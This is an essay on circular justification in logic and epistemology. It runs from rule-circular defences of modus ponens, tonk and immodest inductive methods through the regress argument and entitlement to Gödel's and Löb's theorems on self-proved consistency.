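In *Deviant Rules*, Sascha Bloch and three colleagues have since tried to show that modus ponens and modus morons are not on a par, using natural deduction, a style of proof that gives each logical word its own rules. Haack replies in *The Grounds of Logic* that she never thought modus morons was a good rule, even forty years earlier. The problem is that passing a self-test is a poor reason to trust modus ponens if modus morons, which everybody knows is a bad rule, passes too.

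*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (Huber, 2017) proposes to justify induction deductively, relative to one end, and deduction inductively, relative to a different end. Neither kind of reasoning then has to support itself, but someone who doubted both would still have no accepted form of reasoning to start from.

### What a circular defence is for

Michael Dummett held in 1991 that rule circularity ruins an argument only when the argument is meant to persuade someone who doubts the rule. A philosopher who wonders why we are entitled to use modus ponens wants an explanation and doesn't doubt that the rule is valid, so he can accept an explanation that uses it.

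Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, quotes this passage but says he doesn't understand what it would be to explain why a logical law is true, unless the explanation is that we made it true by convention, which he rejects. He instead defends rule-circular arguments on the ground that without them we would have no justification for basic logic.

If nobody may use a rule to defend that same rule, and modus ponens is our only basic rule, then no argument can justify modus ponens. Saying that we cannot conceive of a counterexample doesn't help, because a claim like "I cannot conceive of a married bachelor" reports a short piece of reasoning. W. V. Quine suggested that experience justifies logic as it justifies physics, because we keep whichever combination of theory and logic best predicts our observations. But finding the best combination also takes logic: we must reason that the best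 predictions have a certain feature, that these predictions have it, and that these are therefore the best. So the ban leaves us with no justification of any kind for believing that modus ponens is valid. Boghossian thinks that if we could never be justified in believing that, we could hardly be entitled to reason by modus ponens, and then we wouldn't be entitled to the reasoning that led to this conclusion.

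This is a strong argument against the ban, though it doesn't explain how a rule-circular argument can justify anything. To explain that, Boghossian needs a source of entitlement to modus ponens other than a prior belief that it is valid, and he appeals to the meaning of "if". He holds that the word gets its meaning from certain inferences that people are disposed to make with it, including modus ponens. Someone without any such disposition couldn't wonder whether modus ponens is valid, because he would have no thoughts containing "if". So a person is entitled to use a rule that helps to fix the meaning of his words, even if he has never defended the rule or noticed that it has this role. He can then use the rule to argue that it is always valid.

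Boghossian admits that this will not convince a sceptic about modus ponens. He concludes that some justifications are "non-suasive", meaning that a person can have a good reason for a belief and still be unable to use it to persuade a determined doubter. He thinks our justification for believing that other people have minds is also non-suasive.

### Tonk

Boghossian also has to exclude bad rules, such as one that lets us infer from any claim that all snow is white. Someone defending this rule could suppose that a claim is true and use the rule itself to infer that all snow is white. They could then conclude that if the claim is true, all snow is white. Because this works for any claim, it would follow that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood.

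A better-known example is the connective "tonk", which Arthur Prior invented in 1960. It has two rules:

$$\frac{A}{A \text{ tonk } B} \qquad\qquad \frac{A \text{ tonk } B}{B}$$

The rule on the left resembles one for "or", since "A" does entail "A or B". The rule on the right resembles one for "and", since "A and B" does entail "B". Together they prove anything:

1. Grass is green.
2. So grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese.
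3. So the moon is made of cheese.

Crispin Wright pointed out that a habitual user of "tonk" could defend its rules by using them. The user stipulates that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. He then supposes P, so "P" is true. One of the rules allows him to infer "A tonk B" from "A", so he concludes that "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. It follows from the stipulation that "P tonk Q" is true, so he has shown that if P, then P tonk Q. A similar argument defends the other rule, which allows him to infer "B" from "A tonk B".

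Under Boghossian's restriction, a rule-circular argument justifies belief in a rule only if the rule helps to fix a meaning for the person who uses it. The snow rule fails because it does not help to fix the meaning of "all" or "snow". The tonk rules fail because there is no meaning for them to fix. The rule on the left requires "A tonk B" to be true whenever A is true, and the rule on the right requires it to be false whenever B is false. When A is true and B is false, "A tonk B" would have to be both true and false, so "tonk" has no truth table.

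The restriction gives the right results, but partly because Boghossian's account excludes invalid rules by definition. He holds that a rule fixes a meaning only if some meaning makes the rule valid. That leaves his defence in much the same position as Alston's. If modus ponens is a good rule, people who use it can justify their belief that it is, but a devoted user of "tonk" can say the same about his own rules. We can show that the tonk user is mistaken by trying to write out a truth table for "tonk", but we have to use our own logic to do so.

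Philosophers also disagree about "tonk" itself. Nuel Belnap observed in 1962 that its rules are compatible with other notions of logical consequence, and Romero Rodríguez takes up this point in a recent paper. The proof about the moon works only if its two steps can be chained together, so the rules may be harmless in a logic that doesn't always allow chaining. *Talking with Tonkers* goes further and disputes the consensus that "tonk" refutes the view that any set of rules can fix a meaning and that such rules are automatically valid. If that view is correct, Boghossian's restriction does not exclude the tonk rules for people who use "tonk" according to them.

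Timothy Williamson objects that someone can fully understand a logical word, such as "if", while rejecting the rule that supposedly gives it its meaning, in this case modus ponens. The logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens in 1985. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But it wasn't reasonable to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. McGee may be wrong about this, but he clearly knows what "if" means. Boghossian could answer that McGee still uses modus ponens with simple conditionals, and that this is enough to give the word its meaning. He would then have to explain which uses of a rule matter,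 and in 2001 he had already listed what makes a rule meaning-constituting among the questions still awaiting a definitive answer.

Boghossian has since partly changed his position. In 2001 he wrote that "intuition" seemed to name the mystery rather than solve it. According to *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023), he now thinks that understanding can explain only some of what we know without experience, and that intuition helps justify many traditional examples of such knowledge. Williamson is sceptical of this role for intuition too.

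### Methods that recommend themselves

Counter-induction, modus morons and the tonk rules all pass when judged by their own standards. Such a test may still be useful, since a rule could fail it. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis worked out what failure would mean. He defines an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. A person can use such a method to estimate the speed of a racehorse or the accuracy of various inductive methods. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines ranking consumer magazines, where a reader would need to know which magazine to trust before using its rankings to choose one.

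Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. If *Consumer Bulletin* rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable, a reader who trusts the *Bulletin* ought to cancel his subscription to it. Similarly, someone who wants to be as accurate as possible and trusts a method that ranks a rival higher should switch to the rival. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust in a method, but it isn't sufficient, since even crystal gazing can be immodest.

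How much the condition helps depends on how many bad methods meet it. Suppose there are 100 methods, of which 10 are good. All 10 good ones recommend themselves, and so do 60 of the 90 bad ones. The other 30 recommend a rival, so they must be bad and we can discard them. Of the 70 that remain, 10 are good, so the chance that a method is good rises from 10% to only about 14% when we learn that it recommends itself.

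Lewis also found a case in which the condition seems to leave just one method. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ only in a number λ, which measures how cautiously they learn from experience. If there are two colours of ball, and $m$ of the $n$ balls drawn so far are black, the probability that the next one is black is

$$\frac{m + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}$$

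After two draws, both black, the estimate is 55% if λ is 20, 75% if λ is 2, and 100% if λ is 0. Lewis, like Carnap, measured accuracy by mean squared error, and he calculated that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. When all the balls in the sample are the same colour, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. After two black balls, that method gives a 100% probability that every ball is black, and if every ball is black, no other method could be more accurate.

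In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman called the theorem important "if correct". Lewis himself disliked its consequences, because he thought it plainly unreasonable to be certain of anything on the evidence of two balls. He still required immodesty, and preferred to conclude that Carnap's measure of accuracy was the wrong one. He could not have learned this from the method with λ = 0, because its estimate of its own accuracy was the highest possible.

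## Whether any reasoner can avoid the circle

Lewis rejected the method with λ = 0 because he already thought it unreasonable to be certain of anything after seeing two balls. A defender of the method could ask what justified that opinion, then what justified Lewis's answer, and so on. The ancient sceptics saw only three possible outcomes. The person answering can stop at something he merely assumes, return to something he has already said, or keep giving new reasons forever.

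Human weakness has nothing to do with it. A reasoner with a perfect memory and unlimited time would still have to use some principle when it examined its principles, and if it had only its own to use, it would face the same three options. The regress argument turns this into a case for scepticism. In the version that Demski gives in *Circular Reasoning*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every belief needs a justification.
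2. A justification always rests on other beliefs.
3. So every chain of justification either returns to a belief it has already used or goes on for ever without repeating.
4. Neither kind of chain justifies anything.
5. So no belief is justified.

Sceptics accept the whole argument, but anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. Foundationalists say that some beliefs need no justification, or that something other than a belief can justify them, as feeling rain might justify the belief that it is raining. Coherentists hold that some circles can justify beliefs, and infinitists hold that endless chains of reasons can.

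Mathematicians can safely stop at axioms because a proof shows what follows from them, and whoever applies the theorem can check whether the axioms hold, or nearly hold, in their case. Someone deciding what to believe about the world cannot leave the checking of their premises to anyone else.

### The problem of the criterion

An older puzzle, which Sextus Empiricus recorded in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, reaches scepticism by way of sources of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces it to two premises:

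- We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

A requirement to check every source before relying on it looks harmless at first, because one source can check another. Suppose a man has four sources: sight, touch, memory and the word of his neighbours. He wants to check sight by touch, but he must first check touch against memory, and memory against what his neighbours say. Only sight is left to check the neighbours, and he may not rely on it yet. Having more sources would only delay the problem.

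According to the encyclopedia, this circle is worse than the one in Alston's track-record argument. Here, the man must know that his sight is reliable before he can know it, which is premise circularity. He got into this circle by insisting on checking every source before using it, which he did to avoid epistemic circularity.

Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, asked what we know and how we decide whether we know it. A "particularist" starts with examples of knowledge and looks for a criterion that fits them. A "methodist" starts with a criterion and uses it to test beliefs. A sceptic says that we cannot answer either question until we have answered the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains why Chisholm thought that all three beg the question. Each starts from an assumption that the others reject, without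 further argument for it. The sceptic's assumption is that neither question can be answered independently.

Chisholm sided with the particularists. He objected that a methodist's criterion is both sweeping and arbitrary, and that the empiricist criterion he examined would rule out much of what we plainly know. He defended particularism by saying that "we do know many things, after all", which is what the particularist already assumes. He admitted this, and held that the problem has no solution but that particularism at least lets epistemologists get some work done.

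### Foundations

Foundationalists need not pick their starting points arbitrarily. They look for beliefs that need no support, and some seem to exist. A woman with a headache, for example, doesn't need evidence that she has one. A commenter on Demski's essay added that a foundation need not be obvious at first. A principle may take hard work to understand, but once we understand it, we may need no further reason to accept it.

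A person can't learn much about the world from his headaches alone, though. To draw conclusions about trees and neighbours, he needs something more general, such as the claim that his senses are reliable, and it is hard to see how he could know that directly. We can simply see that every triangle must have three angles, but the senses might have been unreliable, so we can't know that they are reliable in the same way.

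Reid thought that a special faculty, common sense, tells us that our other faculties are trustworthy. But only common sense can tell us that common sense itself is trustworthy. If we had to know this before relying on common sense, we could never learn it. Reid could reply that we learn both facts at once, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts as a coherent position. The encyclopedia also notes how little work this position involves. A disciple who judges his guru reliable by counting successes that the guru himself reports is reasoning badly, but he does gather individual cases. Reid's position is more like believing that the guru is reliable because he says so.

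### Coherence

Coherentists hold that justification belongs to a whole body of beliefs that support one another, including beliefs about where the others came from, so it doesn't need a starting point.

Ernest Sosa combined this with reliabilism by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. "Animal knowledge" is true belief from a reliable source. If Ann's eyes are good, she has animal knowledge that there is a goldfinch at the window, even if she has never thought about eyes. "Reflective knowledge" also requires a coherent view of the world that explains how she came by such beliefs and why their source is reliable. On Sosa's account, the circle therefore starts from knowledge Ann already has through her eyes, which reflection then organizes.

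Cohen and Van Cleve both object that Sosa's account lets a person gain reflective knowledge too easily. She uses her eyes to count how often her eyes have been right, and so acquires animal knowledge that they are reliable. Her beliefs are now coherent enough to become reflective knowledge. Roxanne took the same steps with her fuel gauge, and Sosa's distinction changes only what we call the result at each stage.

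Coherence also leaves many belief systems to choose from, including false ones. A careful novelist can write a long, consistent account of events that never happened. Demski, who favours a mixture of coherentism and foundationalism, accepts that coherence rules out some belief systems but doesn't determine which of the rest to adopt. In his view, the remaining systems are not all equally true, but each is equally justified from its own perspective. Someone hoping to tell good sources from bad ones may therefore still have no way to do so.

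### Hinges and unearned trust

Wittgenstein suggested in *On Certainty* that an inquiry depends on propositions that nobody in it doubts, as a door depends on its hinges to turn. A historian dating a letter takes for granted that the world existed before this morning. Wittgenstein held that we neither know nor justify such propositions, perhaps because he thought they are neither true nor false. That is hard to believe of a sentence like "sense perception is reliable", which looks as if it could be false.

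Crispin Wright lets the hinges be true or false. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), he calls a proposition a "cornerstone" for some area of thought if, without warrant for it, nobody could rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. (Warrant is whatever makes it rational to accept something.) He thinks that sceptics have correctly noticed a circle around each cornerstone:

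| Evidence | Belief | Cornerstone |
|---|---|---|
| It looks just as if I have two hands. | I have two hands. | There is a material world. |
| Tom is groaning and holding his jaw. | Tom is in pain. | Other people have minds. |
| I seem to remember eating eggs yesterday. | I ate eggs yesterday. | The world did not begin today, complete with false traces of a past. |
| Every raven seen so far was black. | All ravens are black. | Nature has regularities. |

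In each row, the evidence supports the belief only for someone who already has warrant for the cornerstone. But the only apparent way to support the cornerstone is to infer it from beliefs like those in the middle column.

Wright describes a similar difficulty about dreaming. If someone measures his desk, the result is no more secure than his independent grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and that he used it properly. Likewise, the result of a test to show that he is awake is no more secure than his independent grounds for thinking that he carried out the test and did not dream it.

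Wright then finds a gap in the sceptic's reasoning. The sceptic has argued that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone, but his conclusion requires that nobody has *warrant* for one. The first claim doesn't establish the second if there is a kind of warrant that requires no evidence, and Wright proposes that there is, calling it entitlement. Pedersen explains in *Entitlements, good and bad* that a person has entitlement to certain basic propositions so long as there is no sufficient reason to think them false.

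Entitlement, if it exists, does block the sceptic's argument. Wright argues that it exists because inquiry has to take some things for granted, and someone who refused to would be paralysed without being any more rigorous. Duncan Pritchard replied that this shows only that trusting our senses is practical, which the sceptic never denied. A man lost in fog on a mountain has to choose some path, but that is no evidence that the path he chooses leads down.

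Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, discuss another worry, which they compare to rising damp. If we merely take the foundations for granted, the same weakness may spread to everything that rests on them. A surveyor who assumes, without checking, that his tape is accurate can measure a field carefully, but his figure for its area still depends on that assumption. Calling the assumption an entitlement means that nobody can blame him for making it, but his figure may still be wrong.

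### Easy knowledge or none

Reliabilism has a simpler reply to the regress. If Ann's eyes are in fact reliable, the chain that supports her belief about the goldfinch ends in that fact, with no further belief to ask about. The drawback is bootstrapping, and *Replies Part IV*, in which Wright answers his critics, explains why reliabilists can hardly forbid such reasoning. Valid deduction from known premises is about as reliable as any way of forming true beliefs could be. A reliabilist who lets someone know that he has hands will therefore find it hard to stop him from deducing that there is a material world.

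Richard Fumerton held that nobody can acquire a justified belief in a source's reliability by trusting that same source. He applied this rule, now known as the No Self-Support principle, to perception and memory as well as induction.

Alexander (2011), in *In Defense of Epistemic Circularity*, argues that a ban on epistemic circularity leads to the scepticism that most of its supporters want to avoid. If no source may support itself, other sources must support it, and these eventually run out. Everything we trust will then depend on some fundamental sources that nobody can justifiably believe to be reliable. A person who never thinks about this may still have justified beliefs. But a reflective person will see that his whole system depends on sources he should not believe to be reliable, so none of his beliefs will be justified.

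Alexander's argument depends heavily on the step from "I can't justifiably believe that my eyes are reliable" to "I shouldn't trust my eyes". Wright would reject that step because he thinks people may trust some things without evidence. The argument is more effective against someone who accepts Fumerton's ban and thinks trust always requires evidence. That person does seem to have nothing left to trust.

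Van Cleve accepted bootstrapping because he thought the alternative was scepticism, a choice reflected in the title of his 2003 paper, "Is Knowledge Easy – or Impossible?". There may be a middle option, because a theory could make knowledge easy from some sources and not from others. Its defenders would then have to specify which sources and justify the distinction.

Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, tries to sort the cases by how a person checks a source's reliability. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, since crystal balls are clearly unreliable, and it is dogmatic to call a witness reliable only because he says he is. But when a witness gives a great deal of testimony, we can assess it critically, and Steup thinks that using it to judge the witness's reliability can be harmless. Steup also argues that we can't do without such reasoning, because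 if every epistemic circle were vicious, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, not even a car.

Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, doubts that any argument of this kind can succeed. If it takes very little to be justified in believing the premises, the crystal-ball gazer can be justified too. If justification requires evidence that the source is a good one, the argument needs its own conclusion as a premise. Sosna therefore looks for justification that doesn't come from evidence, which brings him somewhat closer to Wright's view.

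### Circles with and without doubt

Michael Bergmann, who defends externalism in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, distinguishes people who already doubt a source of belief from people who do not. Suppose a woman has considered whether her colour vision is reliable and has suspended judgment. Her doubt removes her justification for believing that the wall is red, and she can't regain it by looking at more walls. If she had never had the doubt, she would have kept her justification, and circular reasoning could have supported her trust in her colour vision. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) reports that Bergmann concedes that such reasoning cannot help the doubter and adds that people do not normally have such doubts about their faculties.

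Bergmann's distinction has an odd consequence. If two sisters with equally good colour vision look at the same hundred walls, only the one who has never thought about whether her eyes are reliable will come away justified in believing that they are. Bergmann could reply that the other sister has raised a question she can't settle by looking at walls, and that she should see an optician. That is a fair reply for colour vision, but we have no independent way to test perception as a whole. The distinction also doesn't deal with Roxanne, who never doubted her gauge.

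### Endless reasons, and none

Infinitism has few defenders. It requires a person to have another reason available whenever somebody asks, not to recite infinitely many, and this is roughly what a good scholar tries to do. But an endless supply of reasons is easy to produce, even for a false claim. A farmer can say that his field has more than ten sheep because it has more than eleven, that it has more than eleven because it has more than twelve, and so on without end. Every step is valid and no reason is repeated, yet the field may contain only three sheep. An infinitist therefore has to say what makes some endless chains better than others. If the better ones at some point involve looking at the field, they start to resemble chains that rest on foundations.

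Scepticism is the only response to the regress argument that rejects none of its premises. A sceptic can also avoid Chisholm's charge of begging the question if he borrows all his premises from his opponents. He can show philosophers who say that every source requires a prior check what follows from that requirement, without believing it himself. But then he has given anyone who drops the requirement no reason to be a sceptic. If he asserts the premises himself and draws the conclusion, he must admit that his belief in the premises isn't justified either.

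### Reflective loops

Two essays from outside academic philosophy defend a middle position, in which we question everything but use whatever we have to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, begins *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* with the problem of induction and admits that the rules of probability do not solve it. Suppose that someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is

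$$\frac{3+1}{9+2} = \frac{4}{11}$$

If the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the remaining eleven are red, and the probability is 7/11. Both people have calculated correctly from the same nine balls, and they disagree because they started with different assumptions about the urn.

Yudkowsky advises treating "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question. We can ask how well our brains have done on various problems, and why natural selection would have produced brains that work at all. We have to use our brains to answer, since we have no alternative. He distinguishes this from declaring some assumption beyond question, and insists that nothing is exempt from criticism just because a loop is unavoidable.

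He also gives an example of a bad loop. Someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. (The real figure is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ grams.) If the first statement were enough to justify the second, one could discover the mass of a helium atom without observing anything.

Demski complains that Yudkowsky never says how a good loop differs in structure from a bad one, only that common sense should be able to tell them apart. Yudkowsky's examples always pass through some claim about how a mind reaches its conclusions, and Demski considers whether this is what distinguishes good loops. But a believer can argue that his faith is trustworthy because God gave it to him, and this loop also passes through a claim about his mind. Yudkowsky replies to the believer that prayers go unanswered and that the creation story doesn't make sense.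 These may be good objections to what the believer says, but they don't address the form of his argument.

Demski seems to be right about this. The helium example does suggest a test of whether a process would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. The sheet fails because it would show 20 grams whatever helium weighed, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But passing the test depends on how the process is connected to the facts, and nobody can tell that from an argument's structure.

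Demski permits more than Yudkowsky does. If a man believes in God because of the Bible and in the Bible because of God, Demski sees no error in the form of his reasoning, provided he is explaining what he thinks and not trying to convert anyone. A critic should dispute his premises instead. Demski gives a circle slight credit for being consistent, and that applies here too, because this circle could have been inconsistent. If the Bible had claimed to be the work of an all-knowing deceiver, believing it would have given the man a reason to stop believing it.

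A commenter objected that anybody can construct a simple circle for any conclusion. "The moon is made of cheese, so the moon is made of cheese" has the same form as "the moon is made of rock, so the moon is made of rock". The two arguments must therefore give their conclusions equal support, and since they can't both make their conclusions more probable, neither gives any. This is correct for circles constructed to reach a chosen conclusion, because they had no chance of failing, but it doesn't refute Demski's claim about a large body of beliefs in which a contradiction might have turned up. Another commenter noted that people usually give the best reason they have, so hearing a circular one is weak evidence that there is nothing better.

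### Persuading, justifying and correcting

People cite the regress in support of three conclusions, and it does not support them equally well:

- No argument can persuade every possible doubter.
- No belief is justified.
- No reasoner can correct its own principles.

No argument can persuade every possible reasoner. Someone could always reject a premise or, like Carroll's Tortoise, accept all the premises and refuse to draw the conclusion. Yudkowsky remarks that no argument can be explained to a rock.

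The regress argument shows that no belief is justified only if circles, endless chains and unearned starting points never justify anything. That premise needs its own defence, because failure to persuade can't establish it if Boghossian is right that some justifications are non-suasive, meaning that they don't persuade someone who doubts the conclusion. Foundationalists, coherentists, reliabilists and Wright all deny part of the premise. Each of their positions has drawbacks, but the regress argument gives no reason to think that these are too serious to accept.

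The regress does not support the claim that reasoners cannot correct their own principles. Suppose Greta runs a café at a ferry landing and wants to know each morning whether the ferry will be late. Her only rule is to expect whatever has happened on most of the days in her records. The old ferry was late on 200 of the first 300 days. Then the company bought a new one, which was late on only 10 of the next 100. That makes 210 late days out of 400, so under her rule Greta should still expect a late ferry.

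Greta's nephew suggests that she count only the last thirty days. She goes back through her records to see how well the two rules would have worked.

| | First 300 days | Last 100 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta's rule right | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Nephew's rule right | 195 | 83 | 278 |
| Only Greta's rule right | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Only the nephew's rule right | 5 | 82 | 87 |

The rules have disagreed on 106 days, and the nephew's was right on 87 of them. Greta's own rule is to expect what has happened on most occasions, so by that rule she should expect the nephew's to be right the next time they disagree. The rules disagree about tomorrow. Her rule therefore leads her to expect that the ferry will be late, and also to believe the nephew's rule, which predicts that it will be on time.

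Greta can't accept both. She wanted a rule to make good predictions, and applying hers now leads her to choose her nephew's, so she switches. Yudkowsky advises anyone who revises a principle to look at things again using the new one. When Greta does, she finds that over the last thirty days the nephew's rule was right 27 times and hers three times, so the switch is also justified under the new rule.

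Greta's nephew supplied an idea, but she judged it by her own rule and her own records, not by a principle from outside all reasoning. She had to be willing to apply her rule to itself, and she relied throughout on her eyesight, her arithmetic and the assumption that past success is a good sign. She could later examine any one of these by relying on the rest. But a counter-inductivist would conclude from the same 400 days of records that the old rule was about to start winning, because it had lost 87 times out of 106.

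## What a formal system can prove about itself

Greta never questioned her arithmetic when she counted the late ferries. To prove that arithmetic is reliable, she would have had to decide which assumptions to use. This question is vague for most of the principles people reason by, but mathematicians have made it exact for arithmetic and answered much of it.

Logicians write reasoning down as a formal system, which has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A sentence is provable if some proof ends with it. Checking a proof takes no judgment, so a computer can do it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. PA also has axioms for mathematical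 induction (which is unrelated to Hume's problem of induction). These let us conclude that every number has a property if zero has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system may not be sound. For example, a system with the single axiom "7 is even" and nothing else about numbers is consistent but not sound.

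Inconsistency is much worse than one false theorem because an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, just as the rules for "tonk" did. Suppose a system proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. From A, it follows that either A or B is true. Not-A rules out A, so B follows.

PA's axioms mention only numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to code every sentence and every proof as a number, much as a computer stores text. "P is provable" then becomes a statement about numbers, which logicians write as □P. The consistency of PA becomes the statement that 0 = 1 is not provable. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, a system cannot prove its own consistency if it meets these conditions:

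- It is consistent.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to derive the basic facts about its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, which concerns soundness one sentence at a time. A system that could show itself sound about a sentence P would prove □P → P, or "if P is provable, then P". Löb showed that a system with enough arithmetic proves this only when it also proves P:

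$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove the conjecture, then it does not prove the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" either, even though anyone who trusts PA would accept that sentence.

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

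- **D1.** If the system proves A, it proves □A.
- **D2.** The system proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- **D3.** The system proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because even modest arithmetic can verify any particular proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside the system. The proof also uses a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's coding gives such a sentence for every P. Now suppose that the system proves □P → P.

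1. □P → P (by assumption)
2. L → (□L → P) (from the way L was built)
3. □(L → (□L → P)) (from 2, by D1)
4. □L → □(□L → P) (from 3, by D2)
5. □L → (□□L → □P) (from 4, by D2)
6. □L → □□L (by D3)
7. □L → □P (from 5 and 6)
8. □L → P (from 7 and 1)
9. L (from 8, since L is equivalent to □L → P)
10. □L (from 9, by D1)
11. P (from 8 and 10)

L resembles the sentence "if this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese", which leads to Curry's paradox. If we replaced "provable" with "true", line 1 would hold for every P without any assumption, and we could prove anything. Löb's argument avoids the paradox because it applies only when the system can prove line 1.

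nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, derives Gödel's theorem by taking P to be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. A conditional whose second part is false is true exactly when its first part is also false, so "0 = 1 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

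### What a consistency proof would be worth

Suppose Gödel had been wrong and someone who doubted Peano arithmetic (PA) found a proof in PA that PA is consistent. The proof would give her no more reassurance than Reid's questioner gets from a man's own claim to be honest. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including its own consistency, so the proof's likelihood ratio in favor of consistency would be at most 1.

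By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if its axioms can be listed by an algorithm and it includes enough arithmetic. An inconsistent system of this kind always can, because it proves every statement, so anybody who finds such a proof should stop using the system. Searching for one could therefore only count against the claim that the system is consistent, unlike a no-lose investigation, which can only support the claim it tests.

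A system can also prove something false about itself. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is, so we can add "PA is inconsistent" as a new axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system contains PA, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent, even though it is consistent.

None of this is a reason to doubt arithmetic. Mathematicians accept PA because its axioms seem plainly true of the numbers they count with and long use has turned up no contradiction, not because of a proof in PA. The result was a setback for David Hilbert, who had hoped to prove the consistency of the riskier parts of mathematics, which deal with infinite collections, by elementary methods that hardly anyone doubts. Such a proof would not have been circular, but if PA is too weak to prove PA consistent, then so is every part of it, and the consistency of set theory is even further out of reach.

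Despite the theorem, PA proves many truths about itself, including the derivability conditions above. If PA is consistent, it even proves, for each particular number n, that no proof with fewer than n symbols ends in 0 = 1, since one can check every candidate. But it doesn't prove the single sentence that covers every n.

### Stronger systems and weaker ones

Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a principle that PA lacks. The ordinals extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε₀. Gentzen gave each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A proof of a contradiction would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of these ordinals. Gentzen's principle, transfinite induction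 up to ε₀, rules out such a sequence. The rest of the argument needs only a weak system of whole-number arithmetic.

Gentzen's system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, since each proves things that the other does not, but he thought it less open to question. It uses induction only for simple properties that a calculation can check, whereas PA allows induction on any property it can express. Someone who distrusts PA's induction might still object that it rules out endless descents only through the whole numbers, while Gentzen's rules them out through a much longer series. His proof isn't circular, though it may not help a person who finds ε₀ harder to believe in than arithmetic.

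In 1939, Alan Turing built a sequence of systems that starts with PA, where each new system adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Each system is strictly stronger than the one before it, and someone who believes that PA is sound has reason to accept them all, but none proves its own consistency. After the finite stages, one can combine all these systems into a single system and continue the process from there.

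Past that point, a rung's strength depends heavily on how one describes the ladder, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes. Turing found a way to exploit this, which Goldbach's conjecture can illustrate. Suppose a program lists the ordinary rungs while it checks even numbers for a counterexample. If it finds one, it adds a rung asserting that the whole ladder, including that rung, is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the ladder would then be inconsistent. The next system up asserts that the ladder is consistent, so it proves that the program never finds a counterexample, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

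This does not settle open problems, because the proof exists whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the ladder is inconsistent, and the same system proves the conjecture along with everything else. The proof therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only someone who already knew that the conjecture was true would know that the program described a proper ladder.

Turing conjectured that a sequence of theories would prove every true sentence of arithmetic if each theory extended the previous one by adding □P → P (if P is provable in the previous theory, then P) for every sentence P. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) recounts that Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 but proved the same claim for slightly stronger axioms. These state, for each property, that any number that provably has the property does have it. Every true sentence of arithmetic is then provable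 at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^ω+1). However, Feferman's proof uses Turing's trick of encoding the truths in the descriptions of the sequences. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman himself stressed that his theorem adds little to what anyone can come to know.

Dan Willard looked instead for systems too weak for Gödel's theorem. Building a sentence like L requires a proof that any two numbers have a product, and Willard's systems do not prove this. They use subtraction and division, which never lead to larger numbers, and treat multiplication only as a relation that may or may not hold between three numbers. These systems prove their own consistency, but an inconsistent system would too, so the reason to believe Willard's systems are consistent is his argument from outside them.

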